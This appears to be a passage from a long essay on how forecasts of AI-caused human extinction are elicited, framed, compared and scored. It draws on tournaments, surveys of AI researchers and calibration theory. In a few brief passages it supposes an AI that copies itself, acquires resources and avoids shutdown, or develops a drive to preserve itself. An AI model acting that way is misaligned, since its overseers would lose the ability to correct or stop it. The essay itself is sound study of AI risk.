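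Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when an event seems knowable, and closer to 50% when it seems random. Suppose one player is 25% stronger than another at both chess and poker. Most people would be more confident that the stronger player would win at chess, because luck matters more in poker.

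The researchers asked 150 college basketball fans for the probability that a given team would win each of 28 tournament games, and how predictable or random some of the games seemed. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable a result seemed, the fans' probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In the quarter of ratings where the games seemed most knowable, 16% of the probabilities were exactly 0% or 100%, compared with none in the quarter where they seemed most random.

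Another experiment asked 199 people to compare the temperatures of American cities. Some questions were about the average for the previous year and others about one day picked arbitrarily from it. Tannenbaum and colleagues described the answers with a formula:

odds that A is warmer than B = (warmth of A / warmth of B)ᵏ

Each person supplies their own warmth ratings, and k measures how strongly a difference between the ratings affects the probability they give. If k is 0, the answer is always 50%. The average k was 2.17 for questions about a year and 1.53 for questions about a single day. At these averages, someone who rated A twice as warm as B would give A about an 82% chance of being warmer over a year and about a 74% chance on a single day.

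People should be less sure about a single day's temperature, because temperatures vary more from day to day. But wording can also change the estimate when the event is exactly the same. In a small study, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 34 basketball fans for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. They told another 41 fans that the teams would play on 20 February, 21 March and 3 April, then asked about the same 21 March game. The average probability of a Bulls win was 72% in the first group and 63% in the second. Across three pairs of teams, fans who heard about the other dates gave probabilities closer to 50%.

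Reminding fans that the teams would meet several times gave them almost no information about which team was stronger, yet it made their forecasts more cautious. That caution could improve or worsen a forecast. Someone who gives every baseball team a 50% probability of winning is well calibrated but has poor resolution, which is the ability to tell strong teams from weak ones. When people saw an event as more knowable, they gave more extreme probabilities and their resolution generally improved. Their calibration generally worsened because they were already overconfident. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall accuracy.

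### What this suggests about replays

These experiments did not ask anyone to imagine history running again, so what follows is an inference. Like the list of basketball dates, replays present a single event as one of many similar trials, which may make it seem more like a matter of luck. If so, replay wording should move estimates towards 50%.

The temperature experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The value of k for single days was about 0.7 times the value for whole years. If replay wording weakened a forecaster's response to evidence by the same proportion, the forecaster's odds would be raised to the power 0.7:

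| Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

The change is proportionally largest for the smallest probabilities. But the experiments mostly involved events that people considered far more probable than 0.1%, and this table isn't suitable for correcting a real forecast. The effect may also be weaker for someone who already thinks of AI risk as a matter of luck.

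Any such shift would be a mistake for someone like Omar, because a hidden flaw in today's training methods would be the same in every replay. His estimate should stay at 20%, but the phrase "20 in 100" could make him treat his uncertainty like Ruth's. He can avoid this by first asking how sure he is that the flaw exists, then how many replays would end badly if it does.

### Other endings of the Cuban missile crisis

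Forecasters usually imagine replays with some details filled in rather than as plain counts. They might picture a treaty that fails or a laboratory that ignores a warning. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how imagining such details affects experts' judgments about the past.

Some experts on world politics believe that general laws explain major events, for example that nuclear weapons deter rival powers from fighting. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were strongly committed to such laws and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Such an expert would expect almost every replay of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to end peacefully. But many experts surprised themselves when the researchers encouraged them to work through particular alternatives.

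Some experts considered war over Cuba as a single possibility, while others considered specific kinds of war separately, such as a local clash or a nuclear exchange. Considering each kind separately made war seem more probable in total. For example, suppose an expert gives 75% to a peaceful ending and 25% to war, but gives 15%, 10%, 8% and 7% when asked separately about four kinds of war. These add up to 40%, so the expert's probabilities for peace and war total 115%. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them.

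A forecaster might imagine replays of history in which AI causes a catastrophe through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a war or a slow loss of human control, and find each one plausible. If all the replays that go well remain one vague group, the forecaster may overestimate the risk. Someone who imagines many ways for governments and engineers to prevent a disaster may underestimate it. Carlsmith had a different worry, that dividing one story into steps that must all happen tends to make its probability too low.

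Dividing exactly 100 replays among possible futures prevents impossible totals, such as 75 for safety and 40 for catastrophe. But a forecaster may still give too many replays to the futures described in most detail. It helps to divide safe and catastrophic futures into equally specific scenarios and to compare the result with an estimate made before imagining any details.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

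The largest known effect of wording on forecasts of human extinction appears in forecasts by the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of its work on the XPT. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both close to the experts' figures.

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute gave ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked people to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X".

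| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

One explanation is that percentages inflate estimates of small risks. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but not impossible may write 1% or 2% without meaning that it is as probable as drawing one particular ball from an urn of 100 or 50. Few people would naturally write 0.0001%. In the "1 in X" format, "1 in 50" looks frighteningly high, and "1 in a million" is as easy to write as "1 in a thousand".

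The other explanation is that the examples lowered the answers. Someone who has just read that a newborn's chance of becoming president is 1 in 10 million may choose a similar number for another remote event. The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, suspiciously close to this example. If the list had instead included the roll of a die and the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, the answers might have been far higher.

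The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate the two effects. An experiment with four groups could separate them. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X", and only one group in each format would see examples of rare events.

There are still good reasons to doubt the lower figure. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 15 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 and continued at the same rate, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years. Yet our species has existed for only about 300,000 years, and people now have nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens. Ord's estimate for asteroids alone, 1 in a million, is also 15 times higher. It seems unlikely that hundreds of graduates considered all this and decided that extinction was even less likely.

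The 5% estimate could still be wrong. People whose answers move from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million when the question changes probably had no definite probability in mind beforehand. Their answers agree better on relative risk. AI accounted for 40% of the median extinction risk in the first survey and 50% in the second, although medians for different questions don't necessarily combine this way. People may be able to rank dangers even if they can't estimate how large any of them is.

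The wording of a replay question could raise or lower the estimate. "In how many of 100 replays do people go extinct?" discourages answers below 1%. "How many replays would you need before you expected one extinction?" is another form of the "1 in X" question, so it leaves room for much smaller answers. A forecaster can try both wordings, compare the risk with drawing a particular ball from an urn of 100 and from an urn of a million, and revise until the answers agree. This makes the forecaster's credence consistent, but whether it is reasonable still depends on the evidence about AI.

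The effect is probably smaller for specialists and superforecasters, though the follow-up survey covered only the public. Many specialists had settled views about AI risk before the tournament, and superforecasters are used to comparing small probabilities. But a much smaller effect would still matter. If different wording lowered the AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction only a hundredfold, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 3,300. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

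## What experts and superforecasters said about AI risk, and why they differ

In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Both groups answered the same question in the same format, so wording alone can't explain why they disagreed. For 2100, the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. (The 0.225% figure comes from the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament.) The two groups discussed such questions for months and barely changed their estimates.

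### The tournament of 2022

Published accounts disagree about how many of the 169 forecasters belonged to each group. The summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of the experts specialised in fields other than AI. The 3% median for extinction comes from only 29 AI experts who answered that question.

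The forecasters first gave their probabilities alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, so that the two sides had to argue with each other before forecasting again. Finally, teams read other teams' forecasts and could revise their own. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

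The institute could not easily reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Under this method, forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and score well if they come close. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations. People who predict others' answers well tend to make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. A forecaster could score well just by knowing what people in the tournament tended to believe.

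| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

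Individual opinions varied far more than these medians. When the institute ranked everyone by the probability they gave for extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 7.5% in the most worried third and 0.01% in the least worried third.

The institute also looked at the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's answers. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were much lower, at 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This seems to be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, because the expert figure comes from five people. Superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members have often compared forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

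Part of the gap concerns timing. In the survey after the tournament, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raised the AI experts' estimates too, but by a smaller factor than the superforecasters':

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
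| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Most of the relative gap between experts and superforecasters disappears when the forecasts assume AGI and extend another century. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as one from AI.

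### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT's AI experts were few and had volunteered for months of work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They ran the survey in autumn 2023, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. They gave respondents one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

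| Probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are far above the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of those researchers said 19% or more.

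Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the second question should get lower answers than the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but naming a route to disaster seems to have made the disaster more believable, as it did for the experts who imagined wars over Cuba. Adding a 100-year deadline, which should also lower the answers, left the median at 5%.

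These figures had barely changed since a smaller survey in 2022, when the first question had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. Between the surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The first question has no deadline, so it is consistent to expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous.

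Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and the 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which we can turn off if it misbehaves. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a program, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

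The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Across the sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and survival. Field suggests that better explanations might change minds, but worried people have more reason to read about safety, so the lack of concern may have caused the ignorance. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in the subject. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the disagreement is mostly about how large the risk is.

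### Forecasts from 2026

The XPT ended before ChatGPT was released, and the AI authors' survey was done before most of today's systems existed. The best guide to how their figures hold up now is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in 2025. Each month the institute puts questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

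The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, defined much as in the XPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
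| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even the figure for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any particular pace of progress. The difference probably comes more from who the experts are than from changing opinions, because LEAP draws on a much wider range of specialists.

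The summary gives no matching figure for the superforecasters, but it includes their forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore take harm from AI seriously, but they become doubtful somewhere between a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills 800 million.

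Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

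Their old estimate of extinction therefore looks out of date by their own reasoning. Now that they consider AGI by 2070 probable, their overall figure should be much closer to the 1% they gave assuming AGI arrives by then. This is a rough inference, because LEAP defines AGI differently and has some different participants. The evidence since 2022 may also have changed how dangerous they think AGI would be.

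An early LEAP wave asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 20% for "rapid" if they expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its *Introducing LEAP* post after a reader pointed this out.

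### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the XPT's two sides had not persuaded each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, neither group's median represents the views of AI researchers as a whole.

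The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other, talking on video calls and forecasting whether AI would cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

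Both groups then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

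Arithmetic limits how much any crux, meaning an event that would change a forecaster's mind, can be expected to narrow a disagreement. A coherent forecaster can't expect news to raise their estimate on average, or they should already have raised it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Suppose an opponent at 1% agrees that the event has a 20% chance but wouldn't change their mind either way. The gap between them would be 5.2 points if the event happened and 28.7 if it didn't. Weighted by probability, that averages 24 points, the same as the gap now.

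People can expect a crux to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is an 80% chance of a warning sign, and would move to 28% if it appeared and 13% if it didn't. The person at 1% thinks the sign has a 20% chance, and would move to 4% if it appeared and 0.25% if it didn't. If the sign appears, the gap between them stays at 24 points, but if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 12.75. In the real project, the two sides mostly agreed about the next few years, so no question due to be resolved by 2030 could narrow the gap very much.

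The disagreement shrank when the researchers asked about the wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics expected the danger to come later, and much of it to be something other than extinction or permanent collapse. If they had spread the 30% evenly over the thousand years, more than 2% would have fallen before 2100.

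Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics evidently thought people could stay in charge for centuries after machines became extremely capable.

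### Did they fail to understand each other?

Poor engagement is a reasonable explanation for the difference between experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some participants who read the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* complained of slow comment threads and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

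The collaboration removed most of these obstacles, but the two groups' views still didn't converge. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out an important point, its opening claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

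Arguments do move people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

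The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the 70% figure can't be generalised to the public. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates leave out replays in which governments step in. Newcomers' estimates changed by an average of 12 percentage points in about an hour, while the sceptics' estimates barely changed during the eight-week collaboration. By the end, the sceptics knew the arguments but didn't believe them.

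### Different starting points

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so the sudden end of humanity would be extraordinary. The concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. These two reference classes give very different base rates.

The concerned group also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary attributed this to the burden of proof. The commenter argued that a sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped people out, but anyone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, which takes many steps. Another replied that this doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually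 wrong even when there is good reason to make them.

The sceptics' summary left out a point that reverses this burden. Suppose an outcome needs six things to happen, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before. The chance of all six happening is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If catastrophe is the outcome that needs all six, the risk is about 26%, but if survival needs them, the risk is about 74%. Carlsmith's stages treat catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps. Someone who thinks safety needs many steps will find a low risk estimate as strange as the sceptics find a high one.

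Different evidence would also sway the two sides. In the collaboration, the sceptics responded most to lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group responded most to progress in alignment research. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Conditional Trees*, which turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated the questions by how much the answers would change their probability of extinction. They gave most weight to whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective. How well alignment was going mattered more to the experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%.

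### Do people look for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were searching for reasons to keep their opinions as well as weighing evidence. If they had only been weighing evidence, four months of discussion should have had some effect. The researchers think participants did this searching more freely on long-range questions, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

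This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will cooperate with people until it is strong enough not to. Someone who believes that should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of bias, though people whose friends are all worried would make the same mistake honestly. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Confirmation-seeking could also affect sceptics, who are no more likely than believers to face an embarrassing result in 2100.

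The experts may have given high figures because people who worry about AI risk are more likely to become experts on it. This probably explains some of the gap between the collaboration's two groups, whom the researchers selected for their views. It is a weaker explanation for the XPT's 3%, because the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, most of whom don't work on safety, gave a median of 5% to a somewhat broader event.

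One reader of the XPT announcement noted that domain experts gave a 0.55% probability to extinction through nuclear war by 2100, against the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio is 7.4, almost the same as the 7.9 for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. So much of the eightfold gap may come from how pessimistic people are in general, or how comfortable they are writing down a number below 1%, rather than from their views on AI.

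### How the four views read the gap

None of these studies set out to compare theories of probability, so what follows is an inference from their results.

A frequentist would say that experts and superforecasters agree about the near future because it resembles cases they have seen, and disagree about extinction because they have no series of similar cases against which to correct their estimates. No pattern of answers could refute this, since it is a claim about what the numbers mean, not how people arrive at them. But it doesn't help predict who will say 0.12% and who will say 20%.

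Different uses of reference classes could explain this disagreement. Freitas-Groff combined the same few classes in different ways and got a range that includes both of the XPT's medians and the sceptics' 0.12%, and ends just below the concerned group's 20%. Researchers could test this explanation by asking both sides to forecast twice, once treating AI as another powerful invention and once as the arrival of a more capable species. If the two sides gave similar answers each time, their disagreement would be about which class to use. If the concerned group still gave answers a hundred times higher, they would have used the classes to justify their forecasts afterwards.

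People who doubt these estimates can point out that the researchers' median doubled when the question mentioned losing control. They can also point to the collaboration, where for both groups one of the most informative things to learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. People may reasonably assume that their peers have learned something, but a group in which everyone waits for everyone else can stay wrong for a long time. However, estimates with no basis would be expected to drift, and these were stable. AI researchers gave the same median in 2022 and 2023, and the collaboration's sceptics stayed close to 0.1% through two months of argument.

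A fairer test of the sceptical view would ask AI experts and superforecasters for estimates in the "1 in X" format, without showing them the examples of rare events. If the experts' 3% fell to about the superforecasters' figure, the disagreement would mostly have been about how to write small numbers. If both groups' estimates fell by the same factor, the gap between them would be real, but neither estimate would deserve much trust.

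For a Bayesian, 0.12% and 20% are credences, and both can be coherent. The best evidence for this reading is that three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates when governments began to take AI risk seriously, as people should when they get relevant news. The collaboration also set up a stricter test by having participants record what they would believe after each possible answer to the cruxes. Most of those questions close in 2030. If participants then change their estimates by roughly the amounts they predicted, they will have been treating them as credences. If they instead find reasons not to become less worried, or decide that a warning sign they had named didn't count, Karger and colleagues will have been right about what people were doing with the evidence.

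## Whether forecasts of unrepeatable events can be checked

Nobody can check until about 2030 whether the collaboration's participants change their minds as they predicted. The outcomes of many other forecasts are already known, so someone deciding whether to trust a forecaster about AI can start with those. But the events forecast usually have little in common, and each happens at most once.

The usual solution is to group forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose a forecaster has given a 20% probability to 50 different events, such as a ceasefire holding until June, a minister resigning and a new rocket reaching orbit on its first flight. About 10 of the 50 should happen. If the events are independent, the count should be between 5 and 15 about 95% of the time, so if 25 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were much too low. These 50 events are not the series of similar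 events that von Mises wanted, because they share only the probability that one person gave them.

Forecasts can be checked together even when their probabilities differ, because a person's probabilities for a set of events add up to the number of events they expect. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applies this to a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Apparently one attack took place. The midpoints of the experts' estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and the upper ends to 5.4. If attacks are independent and the expected number is 2.75, there is about a 24% chance of one or none, so this record barely counts against the midpoints. If the expected number is 5.4, the chance is only about 3%.

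### Dawid's tests for a forecaster

Frequentists try to infer one member's risk from the rate in a group, which leads to the reference class problem. Dawid also tries the reverse. A forecaster gives a probability for each event, using whatever information is available, and Dawid asks what those probabilities imply about groups of events. The events can be of different types, and nobody has to believe that any of them has a true probability.

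Dawid's main example is someone who forecasts rain every day. The forecaster can face increasingly strict tests:

- Over all days, the average forecast should be close to the share of days with rain.
- It should rain on about 30% of the days given 30%, and likewise for every other figure.
- The average forecast and the share of rainy days should also match on days chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day.
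- They should match on days chosen using only what the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

Suppose it rains on alternate days and a forecaster always says 50%. It rains on half the days, as forecast, but the forecaster has missed the pattern. Checking only every second day shows this, because it rains on all of those days or none of them. Von Mises used a similar rule to exclude sequences that a gambler could beat.

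A coherent forecaster must accept these tests, because their own probabilities imply that they are certain to pass in the long run. Dawid also proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all the tests, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the series continues. Coherence alone allows one person to say 0.1% and another 50% forever, but a long enough record can show that at least one of them is wrong, even if no event in it repeats.

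The proof is about an endless series of forecasts, so changing a finite number of them doesn't affect the result. A forecaster who passes every test could change their probability of AI extinction from 10% to 0.1% and still pass. Also, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass whatever happens.

Dawid's more modest practical advice is that if someone's forecasts have held up in many relevant cases, other people can have some limited confidence in that person's next forecast, such as the risk that a particular prisoner will commit a violent act if released. The cases have to be relevant, though. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which few people would believe.

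### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2017. Suppose a forecaster said 60%. Assad stayed, so the Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.4, or about −0.92. If he had lost the presidency, the scores would have been 0.4² = 0.16 and ln 0.6, or about −0.51.

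Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster's credence is c and they report r, the Brier score they should expect is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = c(1 − c) + (r − c)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r equals c. Someone with a credence of 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.33 if they report 90% to sound decisive.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Anyone who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise their average.

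Neither rule works for a forecast of extinction considered alone. If people are still alive in 2100, the person who said 0.1% will score better than the person who said 10%, and someone who said 0% will score best of all. If people are extinct, nobody will calculate the scores, so any score ever calculated would favour the lowest estimate, whether or not it was reasonable.

### What rounding costs

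Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Many analysts still prefer words because they doubt that numbers about world politics mean much. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such numbers do, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project, a research team that trained people to look for comparison classes.

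The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier score. Two bands correspond to a phrase such as "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a list of words from "remote" to "almost certain". With seven bands, a forecast of 2% becomes about 7%. The table shows how much worse the scores became across 380 questions.

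| Bands | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by such large percentages partly because those scores were already close to zero. Even so, their exact figures clearly contained information that rounding removed. This is good evidence that numbers for one-off political events can be more than a feeling.

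Forecasting records are much weaker evidence about tiny probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in the lowest band, below about 14%, the scores of forecasters as a whole got 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better on the median question. Superforecasters' scores got worse on both measures. By a cautious estimate, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The XPT experts' 3% forecast for AI-caused extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both be in the lowest band. The forecasts in the study were also made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, whereas the XPT extinction forecasts looked 78 years ahead.

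### The XPT questions that have closed

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate tournament groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to luck. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which put them at about the 3rd percentile.

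Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
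| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the standard of the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They have since moved on to research mathematics, and by the end of 2026 they had solved some famous open problems.

The four results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the results are independent. The experts gave them 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should then favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four probably happened largely because AI improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single result, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1. Any record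 made up mostly of related questions has a similar problem.

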